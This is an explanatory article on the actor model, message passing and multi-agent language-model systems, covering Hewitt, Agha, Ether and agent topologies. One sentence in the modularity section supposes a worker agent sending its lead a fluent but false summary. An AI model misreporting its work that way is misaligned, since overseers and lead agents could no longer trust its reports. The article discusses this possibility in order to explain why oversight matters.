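# Artificial intelligence as a community of communicating agents: the actor model, message passing and multi-agent debate

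## Processes, messages and agents

A multi-agent system is made up of several agents, which are programs that receive information, decide what to do and act, including by sending messages to one another. One long-standing proposal in artificial intelligence (AI) is to build an intelligent system this way, out of many parts that share no memory and affect one another only through messages. The proposal dates to 1973 and the actor model, a theory of computation whose units act only when they receive a message. Programmers later used the idea in telephone exchanges and secure software. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Groups of these models now divide up tasks, or argue over an answer and revise it, and some runs in 2026 involved thousands of agents.

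Much of the vocabulary is older than language models. It comes from people who wrote operating systems and had to make many activities share one machine.

### Two ways to share a number

A program is a list of instructions, and a process is the execution of those instructions one after another. Andrews and Schneider (1983), in *Concepts and Notations for Concurrent Programming*, call a program concurrent when it specifies two or more processes that may run at the same time. Their example is an airline reservation system in which every terminal has its own process. A single processor can run a concurrent program by switching between its processes. Concurrency makes timing unpredictable. In his lecture notes *Cooperating sequential processes* (1965), Edsger Dijkstra wrote that, apart from the rare moments when processes communicate, designers should treat them as completely independent and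 assume nothing about their relative speeds. A system that works only because one part is slow may break if that part, such as a printer, is replaced with a faster one.

Processes that work together have to communicate. They can do this through shared memory, which they can all read and change, or through message passing, in which each process usually keeps its own values and sends the others what they need.

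Andrews and Schneider show what can go wrong with shared memory. Suppose that a stored number x starts at 0, that process A adds 1 to it and that process B adds 2. The result ought to be 3. But an addition usually takes three steps: the processor loads x into a scratch location, adds to it there, and stores the result back in memory. The steps of A and B can interleave like this:

| Step | Process A | Process B | x in memory |
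|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loads 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | loads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | adds 1, holds 1 | | 0 |
| 4 | | adds 2, holds 2 | 0 |
| 5 | stores 1 | | 1 |
| 6 | | stores 2 | 2 |

A's addition is lost, an error programmers call a lost update. The six steps can run in 20 possible orders. Only two of these give 3, those in which one process finishes before the other starts. Nine give 1 and nine give 2. The orders are not equally likely in practice, so the program may pass many tests and then fail once for no visible reason. A third process of the same size raises the number of orders to 1,680, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical.

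The usual fix is a lock, which makes B wait until A has stored its result. Locks work if all code that reads or writes x uses them.

Message passing offers another way to solve the problem, by giving x a single owner. Lauer and Needham (1978) describe the standard form in *On the Duality of Operating System Structures*. One process has sole access to the data, and it repeatedly waits for a request, carries it out and replies if necessary. Suppose A sends the owner the message "add 1" and B sends "add 2". x goes from 0 to 3 whichever message arrives first. A request that arrives while the owner is busy waits in a queue. No lock is necessary, because only the owner accesses x and it handles one request at a time.

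The choice of requests still matters. If the owner accepted only "tell me x" and "set x to this value", A and B could both ask for x, both receive 0, and then send "set x to 1" and "set x to 2". One update would be lost, as before. A single owner handles each request without interference, but when a plan takes several requests, another process's request can arrive between them. The same kind of error occurs between language-model agents.

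Lauer and Needham compared operating systems built around messages with operating systems built around shared data and locks, and argued that the two are duals. A program in one style has a direct counterpart in the other, with the same logic and, given the same scheduling, the same waiting times. They concluded that neither style is inherently preferable and that the choice should depend on the hardware. Their argument was informal and concerned idealized models, which they likened to frictionless surfaces in physics. If their argument is even roughly right, the case for message passing has to rest on the benefits of separating a system's parts, since messages can't compute anything that locks can't. Separate parts can have their own memories or run on different machines, and people can inspect what passes between them.

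### Waiting for an answer, or not

Andrews and Schneider define synchronous message passing as communication in which a send does not finish until the receiver takes the message. The exchange therefore gives each process some information about the other's progress. In asynchronous message passing, the message goes into a queue and the sender continues without waiting for it to be received.

A sender that carries on without waiting can leave the receiver with stale information. If the owner of x sends A the message "x is 2" and then handles another request that changes x, A's value is out of date. Andrews and Schneider consider this a good reason to prefer synchronous sending. They reject the common reply that asynchronous messages let more happen at once, because a designer can get the same effect by putting an extra process between sender and receiver to hold the messages.

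In many exchanges, a process sends a request and waits for a reply, which may never come. The network may have lost the request or the reply, or the receiver may have crashed partway through the job. The sender can't tell which happened. If A sends "add 1" again, that is correct if the first request never arrived, but if only the reply was lost, the owner adds 1 twice and x ends at 4.

### Agents built on language models

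A large language model takes a text and generates a continuation in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It becomes a language-model agent when another program runs it in a loop and gives it tools, such as a web search or the means to run code. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". On each turn the model reads its instructions and what has happened so far, then writes either an answer or a request to use a tool. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text for the model to read on its next turn. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context windows* likens it to working memory. Instructions, messages, tool descriptions and tool results all take up space in it.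 The window of Anthropic's current Claude models holds a million tokens, but accuracy and recall get worse as it fills. For long tasks the agent may write notes to a file or replace the earlier part of the conversation with a summary.

In the older vocabulary, a language-model agent is a process and its context window is its private state. Another agent can influence its decisions only by getting text into that window. But an ordinary process handles each kind of request by rules a programmer wrote in advance, whereas a language model reads a message as prose and may misinterpret it. Tools can also reintroduce shared memory, because two agents that appear to communicate only by messages may be working on the same files. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of agents that make incompatible changes to one codebase.

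### Peers, lead agents and blackboards

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes a system of agents by its agents, the environment they share, its communication topology (who can send messages to whom) and its orchestration policy (how the system combines results, whether a coordinator can overrule an agent, and when the work stops). Most of the systems designers have tried use one of three arrangements.

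Agents may be peers that send messages directly to one another. Andrews and Schneider give the example of a pipeline in an old operating system. One process reads punched cards and passes their contents to a second, which does the computing and passes lines of text to a third, which prints them. This fixed chain works without a process in charge of the others. But if any agent may send messages to any other, the number of possible connections grows quickly, from 45 pairs among ten agents to 499,500 among a thousand.

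A lead agent, also called a manager or orchestrator, reduces the number of connections. It divides a task, assigns the parts to workers and combines their results, so ten agents need only nine connections. *InconLens* (2026) lists this design among the most widely used in practice, and Anthropic recommends that most developers start with it. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) includes a less rigid design, in which the lead changes the connections between agents as the task goes on.

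Workers usually send the lead only a brief report. According to Anthropic, a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens on a question and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. This keeps the lead's context window clear, but information can get lost because it has to pass through the lead. Suppose several agents review a program, and the one responsible for security finds a flaw in the login system that affects another agent's analysis of the overall design. The other agent learns of the flaw only if the lead notices the connection and passes it on, and Anthropic reports that details often disappear after several such handovers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that workers generally cannot see the whole task, which also makes it hard for them to notice when the lead has divided it badly.

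In 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* described a research system whose lead agent had to wait for all its workers to finish before it could continue. Anthropic wanted to run the agents asynchronously, which would be faster, but had not yet solved the resulting problems of coordination and error handling.

The third arrangement is a blackboard, a shared store that all agents can read and write. Recent papers also call it a forum or shared log. An agent can post information there without knowing which agents will need it. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) presents a system in which agents communicate only through the blackboard and have no separate memories. One agent plans, one criticizes, one looks for contradictions among the posts, and one decides whether the board holds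 enough information for an answer. A control unit still chooses which agent acts next. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) also removes that controller.

When one agent stops in a system without a controller, the others can continue, whereas if a lead agent fails, the whole system stops. But agents without a controller may duplicate work or keep responding to each other's posts without making progress, so Anthropic advises developers to set a stopping rule from the start. A blackboard is also a kind of shared memory, so updates can again be lost if agents can overwrite entries. Letting agents only add entries prevents this, although an agent may still act on outdated information.

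### Modularity and oversight

A system is modular if people can understand, replace or trust each part through its interface alone, meaning the requests it accepts and the results it returns. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed that dividing a program into pieces does not guarantee this. He divided a small program that produces an alphabetical index in two ways. In the conventional version, each module was a stage of the work, such as reading, alphabetizing or printing the lines, and the modules shared tables in memory. In the other version, each module hid one design decision from the rest. Only one module, for instance, depended on how the computer stored the lines, and the others had to call it to use them. Changing the storage format meant changing every module in the first version but only one in the second. Anthropic now gives rather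 similar advice about language-model agents, recommending dividing the work by the information each agent needs rather than by type of work.

Parnas's modules could share one memory instead of exchanging messages, as long as programmers respected the interfaces. *Fault isolation with clients and servers*, a lecture from an MIT course on computer systems, moves from this "soft" modularity to enforced modularity, where the system itself keeps the parts separate. Notes from a 2009 lecture in the same course list what programmers gain when two parts can interact only by request and reply. Neither part can damage the other's private data, and if one crashes or hangs, the other does not fail with it. Errors can still travel inside messages, however, and programmers must still make sure that the answer is right. For example, enforced modularity does not stop a worker from sending its lead a fluent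 but false summary.

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it and correct it. It matters more as people hand over more of the work. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes agents that maintain a codebase, each on its own schedule, while people set the goals and review the output. Message passing can help reviewers because they can examine what the agents send one another. The notes from MIT call the channel between two parts "easier to examine than all of memory", and a system can keep a log of every message. If there is a lead agent, this message log can be quite informative because, as *InconLens* observes, the lead's messages amount to a compact summary of the task's progress.

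But a message log records only what the agents sent. It contains the worker's summary but not the far longer text behind it, and it may omit a file that an agent changed with a tool. The order of events can also be unclear. Anthropic notes that when one security alert sets off a chain of events across five agents, people need careful logging to work out afterwards what happened.

Modularity can conflict with oversight. Parnas wanted an interface to reveal as little as possible about the workings behind it. That suits a programmer who may want to replace the part next year, but it hinders someone who needs to know why the part did what it did. Anyone assessing a system built from communicating agents should therefore ask what the boundary between the parts guarantees and what an observer can learn from the messages.

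## The actor model

In the early 1970s, AI researchers had trouble adding to the knowledge they had written into programs. PLANNER, a programming language that Carl Hewitt developed at MIT, represented knowledge as small procedures that ran when a matching fact or goal appeared. When a program recorded that a person was at the airport, a procedure could add that the person might take a plane. Adding a procedure is harder than adding a logical axiom because the new procedure has to work with the existing ones.

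Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, in *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (1973), looked for a uniform and modular basis for such languages. They wanted to put knowledge in boxes with interfaces, so that a programmer could add boxes, reconnect them, or replace one with any other that satisfied the same interface. They proposed building everything from one kind of object, the actor, which can be used only by sending it a message. Lists, functions, databases and processes all become actors, and a program that uses one can't detect which kind it is.

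*Actor Induction and Meta-evaluation*, a companion paper published the same year by Hewitt, Bishop and colleagues, gives an example of what programmers gain from actors. Suppose a program needs an operation called "rest", which returns everything in a list after the first element. If "rest" is an ordinary function, it contains code for taking lists apart, and someone has to rewrite it to handle character strings, then again for the next kind of data. In the actor version, "rest" only sends the object a message requesting its rest, and each kind of object contains its own code for responding. A programmer can then add strings without changing "rest" or anything that uses it.

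### What an actor does with a message

Agha (1985), in *Actors*, a doctoral thesis written mostly in Hewitt's research group, gives a more exact definition. An actor is a computational agent that maps each message it receives to three things:

- a finite set of messages to other actors
- a new behaviour, which will determine its response to the next message
- a finite set of new actors

A bank account is a simple example. Account(b) denotes the behaviour of an account with balance b, and c is the address where the customer wants the answer sent.

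| Message | Condition | Account sends | Next behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| deposit a, reply to c | none | "done" to c | Account(b + a) |
| withdraw a, reply to c | a is at most b | "done" to c | Account(b − a) |
| withdraw a, reply to c | a is more than b | "refused" to c | Account(b) |

The account creates no new actors here. Its private state is the number b, which no instruction overwrites. The behaviour that handles each message already contains the correct balance. Agha points out that an actor can therefore start on its next message before finishing the last. If a calculation takes about n² steps but the actor can work out its next behaviour in n steps, it can start a new calculation every n steps, given enough processors.

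### How an actor gets an address

To send a message, an actor must have the receiver's address. In Agha's definition, an actor processing a message can use only addresses it already had, addresses contained in the message, and addresses of actors it creates while processing the message. Hewitt later called this restriction locality.

Under these rules, the pattern of connections can change while the system runs. Agha's example is a manager for two printers, which sends each job to the first free printer and a receipt to the user who requested it. The number of users varies, and another printer may be added. With fixed connections, a programmer would have to rebuild the manager for each new user or printer, but a manager that is an actor can start using a new printer once it receives a message containing the printer's address.

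The same rules can keep outsiders away from part of a system. Agha builds a stack, a store that returns the most recent item first, as a chain of actors that each hold one item and the address of the next actor. Other programs have only the top actor's address, and no actor in the chain sends out another's address, so outsiders can reach the lower items only through the top actor. Agha uses the term "receptionist" for an actor that can receive messages from outside the system. Programmers choose the first receptionists. If the system later sends an outsider the address of an internal actor, that actor becomes a receptionist too.

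All this assumes that nobody can make up an address. Hewitt (2010), in *Actor Model of Computation*, describes addresses as unforgeable, but admits that this is a delicate point and suggests enforcing it with encryption or special memory hardware. Hewitt also lists email addresses as one way to implement actor addresses, but they are easy to guess, so locality would not protect an actor that used one. The programming language E had already made unforgeable addresses the basis of its security in the late 1990s.

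### Two withdrawals

In Agha's model, the system eventually delivers every message, but messages need not arrive in the order actors sent them. Agha left the order unspecified because a network that must preserve it can't freely send messages around a broken processor or move actors from a busy machine to an idle one.

Hewitt's 2010 paper gives the example of an account that holds €6 and receives two withdrawals at about the same time, one of €1 and one of €2. Whichever arrives first, €3 remains. Suppose instead that Ann asks for €4 and Ben asks for €5. If Ann's message arrives first, the account pays her and refuses Ben, and €2 remains. If Ben's arrives first, the account pays him and refuses Ann, and €1 remains. Ben's message may arrive first even if Ann sent hers earlier. Both outcomes are correct under the actor model. The model rules out paying both of them, which could happen if two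 processes read the balance from shared memory before either had changed it.

Hewitt calls operations quasi-commutative to the extent that their order doesn't matter, and recommends using them where possible. Where order matters between one sender and one receiver, Agha shows that programmers can restore it by numbering the messages. If message 4 arrives before message 3, the receiver holds it until 3 arrives. Numbering can't establish which of two senders, Ann or Ben, was first, because each numbers messages separately and Agha's model has no global clock. Each actor has its own order of events, and an event at one actor comes before an event at another only if a chain of messages connects them.

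Another customer's request can still arrive between two requests that belong together, such as checking the balance and then withdrawing all of it. Agha addresses this by putting a receptionist in front of the account. It deals with one customer at a time and stores everyone else's requests until that customer sends a "release" message. This acts as a lock made out of messages, so a customer who never sends the release will keep the others waiting.

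Suppose Ann's current account can draw on her savings account when it runs short. The current account can't work out its next balance until the savings account replies, but it can't stop and wait, because an actor must set its next behaviour when it handles a message. In Agha's solution, the current account creates one actor to store incoming requests and another to receive the savings account's reply. It then becomes what Agha calls an insensitive actor, which forwards everything to the store except a message telling it what to become. When the savings account replies, the second actor works out the new balance, tells the current account what to become and answers Ann.

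### A counter with no upper limit

Because delivery is guaranteed but has no deadline, a counter can be certain to stop even though its count has no upper limit. Suppose the counter starts at 0 and, whenever it receives the message "go", adds 1 and sends itself another "go". Someone else then sends it the message "stop". When "stop" arrives, the counter reports its count and ignores any further messages. Agha uses a similar example, a stopwatch that returns to zero when it receives a reset message.

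The counter will stop, because the system must eventually deliver "stop". But any number of "go" messages may arrive first, so the number it reports has no upper limit. Computer scientists call this unbounded nondeterminism, in which a program always finishes but can produce infinitely many different results.

A program that makes its own choices one at a time can't do this. Suppose that at each step a program picks between adding 1 and stopping. Its possible runs form a tree with two branches at every choice. If it can report infinitely many different numbers, the tree is infinite, so by Kőnig's lemma it has an infinite branch. That branch is a run in which the program adds 1 forever. Ruling out that run takes an extra rule, which in the actor model is guaranteed delivery. Agha therefore needed two kinds of step to describe how an actor system develops. The first takes the system to any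 state that can follow when an actor processes one waiting message. The second picks a particular message and takes the system to the first state in which an actor has processed it, however many other messages are processed before it.

Hewitt thought that a theory of computation should allow for this because real machines have no fixed limit on certain delays. One example is the arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two signals came first. When the signals are almost simultaneous, the circuit can remain undecided, and engineers can't guarantee that it will settle by any given time. The rest of the computer may do any amount of work before it does.

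Edsger Dijkstra objected that unbounded nondeterminism could never occur in a real system. Agha replied that it is everywhere, and cited circuits that hover between states as evidence. This evidence seems to me to support the absence of a time limit better than it supports the guarantee that messages eventually arrive. The chance that an arbiter is still undecided shrinks very quickly over time but never reaches zero, so the arbiter is overwhelmingly likely to settle eventually, but not certain to. No test could show that a system breaks the guarantee either, since a message that hasn't arrived may still arrive later.

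Agha's better defence is that the guarantee is a useful idealization. Programmers reason about recursive procedures as if a computer had unlimited memory, although no computer does. Guaranteed delivery lets them prove that a system will respond to a request, whatever else it is doing. Agha gives the example of an actor that computes factorials by sending itself a request for the next smaller number until it reaches 0. If someone sends it −1, it will go on to −2, −3 and so on forever. An ordinary procedure with this bug would never be free to handle another request. The actor still handles every other request, though more slowly, because their delivery is also guaranteed.

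By 2010 Hewitt had weakened the promise. The system makes its best effort to deliver messages, and a sender that waits for a response eventually gets either the response or an error. The sender still can't tell from an error whether the receiver did the work, so Ann's program could get an error for a withdrawal that went through.

### Loops and procedure calls

Because actors can affect one another only through messages, messages also have to replace ordinary control structures such as procedure calls and returns. Hewitt (1976) shows how in *Viewing Control Structures as Patterns of Passing Messages*. A procedure call becomes a request that contains the input and the address of a continuation, the actor that should get the answer. Returning a value means sending a message to that address.

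Hewitt's main example is the factorial of 3, which is 3 × 2 × 1. The recursive version computes this as 3 times the factorial of 2. When the factorial actor receives 3 and the address C, it creates a helper, C′, that will multiply the next number it receives by 3 and send the result to C. The factorial actor then sends itself a request for the factorial of 2, with C′ as the continuation. The iterative version uses an actor called "loop", which sends itself the product so far and the next number to multiply by.

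| Message | Recursive version | Iterative version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factorial receives 3, reply to C | factorial receives 3, reply to C |
| 2 | factorial receives 2, reply to C′ | loop receives 1 and 3, reply to C |
| 3 | factorial receives 1, reply to C″ | loop receives 3 and 2, reply to C |
| 4 | C″ receives 1 | loop receives 6 and 1, reply to C |
| 5 | C′ receives 2 | C receives 6 |
| 6 | C receives 6 | |

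The recursive version builds a chain of waiting helpers, one for each multiplication. The iterative version passes the same address, C, each time and needs no extra storage as it repeats. The messages make this difference obvious, though it can't be seen from the question and answer alone. Hewitt drew these message patterns by hand and hoped to build an "eclectic magnifying glass", a tool that would let programmers choose which events to display and in how much detail.

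Agha adds that the helpers allow work on several problems at once. Because C′ does the waiting, the factorial actor can take another request as soon as it has passed the first one on.

AI researchers usually pictured a problem solver as a single mind exploring a network of goals. Hewitt wanted them to also picture it as a society of experts, each of which might itself be a smaller society, down to the simplest actors. He expected this to make reasoning more explicit, since one expert often demands that another justify a statement or explain why a task is necessary. He also repeated two worries that Allen Newell had raised in 1962. Experts would need a language for sending each other strategies and partial information as well as facts, and the society might become a bureaucracy that passes messages around without making progress. Hewitt responded that actors should criticize the tasks they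 receive. He and others later developed this idea by using the scientific community as a model for programs.

In 1976, Hewitt's group had a working version of an actor language, PLASMA, but it was not ready for large systems, and Hewitt wrote that only a small part of the society metaphor could be achieved at the time. The case for actors in AI rested on arguments and small programs, not on measurements of whether a society of experts solved problems better than a single program.

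### Bankers, monitors and intentions

The 1973 papers also describe ways to check messages and limit what actors spend. Hewitt and colleagues give every actor a banker, a scheduler, monitors and an intention, all of which are themselves actors. A message passes through them in order:

1. The sender's banker approves the computing time and memory that the message will use.
2. The receiver's scheduler decides when the receiver should act.
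3. The receiver's monitors look over the message.
4. The receiver's intention checks that the message and its context meet the receiver's requirements.
5. The receiver acts on the message.

The paper describes an intention as the actor's contract with the outside world. The bank account above has no rule against a withdrawal of −€10, which would pass the test of being at most b and would raise the balance by €10. An intention that accepted only positive amounts would prevent this. Likewise, a banker could stop the computation of the factorial of −1 by refusing to allow more steps.

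The actor model requires only that the system appear to make all the checks each time, so the language it runs in can take shortcuts that nobody can detect. This avoids an endless regress in which bankers, if they are actors, would seem to need bankers of their own.

Intentions also made it possible to reason about a whole system, using a method called actor induction. Suppose that every message from outside satisfies the intention of the actor that receives it. Suppose also that whenever an actor receives a message that satisfies its intention, every message it sends in response satisfies the intention of the receiving actor. Then every message in the system satisfies its receiver's intention. A programmer can therefore check the actors one at a time instead of tracing every possible order of events.

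*Actor Induction and Meta-evaluation* describes a system that passes this test as behaving correctly, but the test covers only the intentions someone has written down. An account that allows negative withdrawals passes if nobody thought to forbid them. Writing down intentions was also a lot of work. Hewitt and colleagues report that when the group's own experts did this for the actor system itself, they had to add a great deal more before they could show that the intentions and the procedures were consistent. Hewitt and colleagues named intent and trust as the most important unsolved problems in privacy and protection. A monitor can examine a message, but the model offers no way to decide whether the sender means well.

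### CSP and the pi-calculus

Other researchers were developing theories of communicating processes at about the same time. Tony Hoare's Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), published in 1978, uses synchronous messages, so the sender and the receiver must both be ready. In Hoare's original version, the processes and their connections are also fixed in advance, whereas actors can create other actors and pass addresses to one another.

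Agha gives several reasons for preferring asynchronous messages. A process can't learn that another is ready unless some signal passes between them, so synchronous communication must be built on asynchronous communication. A process that has to wait for its receiver also can't send a message to itself, because it would wait forever. The counter and the factorial actor both need to send themselves messages.

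Andrews and Schneider's worry about asynchronous messages still applies, since the information in them may be out of date when they arrive. Agha answers that programmers can get synchronous communication by making the sender do nothing else until the receiver acknowledges the message, and accepts that a language might reasonably offer this as a convenience. The dispute is therefore mainly about which kind of communication should be the default.

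The pi-calculus, which Robin Milner, Joachim Parrow and David Walker published in 1992, is closer to the actor model. Its processes communicate over named channels and can send each other channel names, so connections change as they do among actors. But several processes may listen on one channel, and then the sender can't tell which will receive a message. In the actor model, an address always belongs to one actor, even as that actor's behaviour changes. A message log therefore shows which actor each message was going to, but may not show which process a message on a channel was going to.

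### What private state does not guarantee

The actor model guarantees that outside code can read or change an actor's state only by sending it a message, and only if that code holds the actor's address. A bank account written as an actor can therefore be reimplemented without rewriting its customers' programs. The account can still calculate its balance wrongly or pay a thief who has obtained its address. These guarantees also don't provide a way to recover when an actor fails, which Erlang later handled with supervisors, processes that restart others.

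Private state also does not prevent deadlock, in which several parts wait for one another and none can continue. Suppose Ann's current and savings accounts can each draw on the other. She tries to withdraw more than the current account holds, so it sends a request to the savings account and stores all other messages until the answer comes. The savings account is short too, and sends a request back. The current account stores that request, and both accounts wait forever.

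Agha argues that actors can at least detect a deadlock. The usual illustration is a group of philosophers around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. If each picks up the chopstick on the right and waits for the one on the left, nobody eats. An actor that represents a chopstick can still answer messages while the chopstick is in use, so it can tell a waiting philosopher who has it. The philosopher can then ask that neighbour what he or she is waiting for, and continue round the table until the answers lead back to the philosopher who started, which reveals the deadlock. Agha prefers this to rules that prevent deadlock, because large systems have too many shared objects and nobody knows beforehand which ones a task will need. Experience with databases also suggested that deadlocks were rare.

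But actors can only detect a deadlock if programmers have written them to answer such questions. Ann's accounts couldn't detect theirs, because an insensitive actor would store the question with its other messages. People could still find the problem from outside. Agha describes a special mode in which each actor records its own events, and an observer can use these records to reconstruct which message led to which. In Ann's case, the records would show two requests that never got an answer.

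Parts that each work as described may still not combine as expected. Agha discusses a puzzle discovered by Dean Brock and William Ackerman. In rough outline, two components, P and Q, each have two inputs. Both make two copies of every number they receive, mix the copies from the two inputs in any order, and send out the first two. The only difference is that P sends out each number as soon as it has it, while Q waits until it has both. If 5 arrives on one input and nothing on the other, both send out 5 and 5. For any numbers supplied from outside, P and Q have the same possible outputs, so they would look interchangeable in a complete table of inputs and outputs.

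Suppose an actor that adds 1 now connects the output to the second input, and the first input receives a 5. P sends out a 5, which comes back as a 6 and may overtake the second copy of 5, so P can send out 5 and 6. Q waits until it has two numbers before sending anything, and by then both are 5, so it can send out only 5 and 5. Replacing Q with P therefore changes what the whole system can do, even though the table showed no difference between them. To replace a part safely, a programmer also needs to know when the part sends its answers.

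## Ether and the scientific community as a model for programs

The actor model specifies how the members of a society of experts exchange messages, but not how they should settle what to believe or which ideas to pursue. Hewitt and a doctoral student, William Kornfeld, looked to science for an answer. In *The Scientific Community Metaphor* (1981), they argue that research succeeds because scientists work at the same time and hold competing views. They draw on the history and philosophy of science, and use Ether, a programming language Kornfeld had introduced in 1979, to imitate some of what scientific communities do.

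Hewitt (2009), in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs*, later listed features the model takes from science. One is monotonicity, meaning that the body of published work only grows. Scientists who change their minds publish another paper, and the old one stays in the library. Another is pluralism, meaning that science has no central arbiter of truth.

### Assertions and sprites

The parts of an Ether program communicate through a shared collection of assertions, which are statements such as "Susan is a friend of Mary". Any part can add an assertion, but none can change or remove one. A sprite is a procedure that waits for assertions matching a pattern. In an example paraphrased from Kornfeld (1980), *A Synthesis of Language Ideas for AI Control Structures*, a sprite waits for assertions that X is a sociable person and that X is a friend of Y, then asserts that X sends Y Christmas cards.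 If the collection also includes "Susan is a sociable person", the sprite adds "Susan sends Mary Christmas cards", which may trigger other sprites.

A sprite responds even if the program creates it after the assertions it is waiting for. Programmers can therefore write experts separately, without knowing which will run first. Programmers also don't need addresses, as they would with actors, because a sprite responds to a matching assertion regardless of its source. This helps when a fact concerns several objects. Suppose a geometry program has an actor for each point and line. No actor is the obvious one to look for a rhombus, but a sprite can wait for assertions that four lines are equal and form a closed path. Kornfeld admits that the sprite in the paper has a bug, because it also responds to two equal lines that share a point. Fixing it takes two more conditions in that sprite and no changes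 elsewhere.

In *Using Parallel Processing for Problem Solving*, Kornfeld (1979) says that deadlock and race conditions, which are errors that depend on timing, can't occur in Ether. Updates can't get lost, because no part of the program can overwrite an assertion. Two sprites that each wait for the other's assertion will still do nothing, but they hold no lock that would keep other sprites waiting.

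The same rule makes it hard to act on the absence of an assertion. A sprite that goes ahead because no objection has arrived may do so just before one does. Ether partly remedies this by letting a program detect when a group of processes has run out of work.

Speed was a more serious problem. Any assertion might match any sprite, so in a simple version of such a language every interaction slows down as the collection grows. Indexes can help, but Kornfeld warns that slightly more powerful pattern matching may need a far more complicated index. The proposed solution was to let ordinary procedures supply facts stored in other forms, so that a program could compute the length of a list when a sprite needed it instead of storing an assertion about it. By 1980 Kornfeld had not yet built a problem solver that made much use of this.

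### Rival viewpoints

If assertions are permanent, a program needs a way to try out ideas that may be wrong. In Ether, the program creates a viewpoint, which holds a set of assumptions and everything that follows from them. A viewpoint can have subviewpoints, which inherit its contents and add further assumptions.

Kornfeld (1981), in *The Use of Parallelism to Implement a Heuristic Search*, tested this on puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit. The program has an actor for each letter, each digit and each column of the sum. Each letter starts with ten possible digits. When a letter loses one, its actor sends a message to the actors for the columns containing that letter, which then determine what else has become impossible. This elimination stops before it solves the puzzle, even though there is only one solution. The program then chooses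 the letter with the fewest digits left and opens a viewpoint for each of those digits.

Worked by hand, the puzzle goes roughly like this:

1. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O. So E is either 0, or 9 with a carry of 1 from the column to its right. The program opens a viewpoint for each.
2. If E is 0, A + A must end in 0, so A is 5, because E already has the 0. If E is 9, A + A plus a carry must end in 9, so A is 4. The assertions "A is 5" and "A is 4" can both stand because they belong to different viewpoints.
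3. Neither viewpoint settles the other letters, so the program adds assumptions inside each. Suppose that under E = 9 it tries D = 5. Then D + D is 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. R must be odd, because it is the last digit of L + L + 1. R also equals 5 + G + 1, which is at least 7, and E has the 9, so R is 7 and G is 1. L must be 8 to give both the 7 and the carry that A needs. That leaves 2, 3 and 6, which fit only as O = 2, B = 3 and N = 6.
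4. Meanwhile, every assumption the program tries under E = 0 leads to a contradiction, such as a letter with no possible digits. If the program exhausts them before it finds the answer, it asserts in the parent viewpoint that E can't be 0 and stops all work on that possibility.

The answer is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970. Because subviewpoints inherit facts from their parents, a failure in one line of work can also narrow the others.

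### Sceptics and sponsors

In these puzzles, working out the consequences of an assumption may confirm or refute it. Ether programs can also include processes that only try to refute. Kornfeld (1979), in *ETHER*, calls them opponents, and they correspond to the sceptics in a scientific community.

Suppose some processes, the proponents, are trying to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive integer n. Another process, the sceptic, tests n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The formula gives primes up to n = 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The sceptic asserts this, and the system stops the proponents and gives their processing time to other work. Without the sceptic, the proponents might have continued indefinitely.

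Ether's command for stopping work is "stifle", and stifled work can't restart. A sceptic with a faulty argument could therefore end a promising line of research for good, which is harsher than what usually happens in science.

Someone also has to decide how much effort each idea deserves. Hewitt uses the term "sponsor" for whatever provides a computation with processing, storage and communication, much as funding bodies support research. The bankers of 1973 approved the cost of individual messages, whereas a sponsor can support a whole line of work. In Kornfeld's puzzle program, a manager process does this job and uses a tenth of the processing time itself. It favours viewpoints in which the letters have few digits left, because these should soon produce either an answer or a contradiction. If nᵢ is the number of digits still possible for letter i, each viewpoint receives processing time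 in proportion to

((10 − n₁)² + (10 − n₂)² + … + (10 − n₁₀)²)²

A viewpoint scores 409,600 if every letter has two possible digits and 62,500 if every letter has five, so the first kind gets about six and a half times as much processing.

### Four searches on one processor

Kornfeld ran the program on ten puzzles, first with one line of search at a time and then with up to four. The computer's single processor switched between the lines, so the second method had no extra computing power.

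| Puzzle | One line (seconds) | Four lines (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER + CHILL = SLEEP | 2,868 | 348 |
| RIVER + WATER = SHIPS | 1,920 | 554 |
| DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT | 377 | 140 |
| MIGHT + RIGHT = MONEY | 79 | 246 |
| TRAVEL + NATIVE = SAVAGE | 78 | 335 |
| All ten puzzles | 6,952 | 2,519 |

Using four lines of search was faster on six of the ten puzzles and slower on the rest. The two hardest puzzles account for nearly 90% of the time saved. Kornfeld compares the extra lines to insurance against choosing a bad branch.

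Alternating between branches saves time only when some are much longer than others and the program can't tell in advance which ones. Suppose that two branches both lead to an answer, one after 10 steps and the other after 1,000. A program that picks one at random and sticks to it needs 505 steps on average, while a program that alternates between them needs at most 20. But if the branches take 10 and 12 steps, sticking to one takes 11 on average and alternating takes about 20.

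Kornfeld's program also needed more than concurrency to beat an ordinary search that tried one branch at a time. When all the branches ran at once with equal shares of the processor, the program was considerably slower than the ordinary search. Giving promising branches larger shares helped, but the ordinary search was still faster on average. The version that beat it also limited how many branches ran at once, remembered which letters had been informative, and usually tested different letters at the same time. Kornfeld tried limits from two to seven branches, all of which beat running a single branch. Four did best, though Kornfeld warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. The same ten puzzles were used to choose four and to measure its advantage, so the advantage would probably be somewhat smaller on new puzzles.

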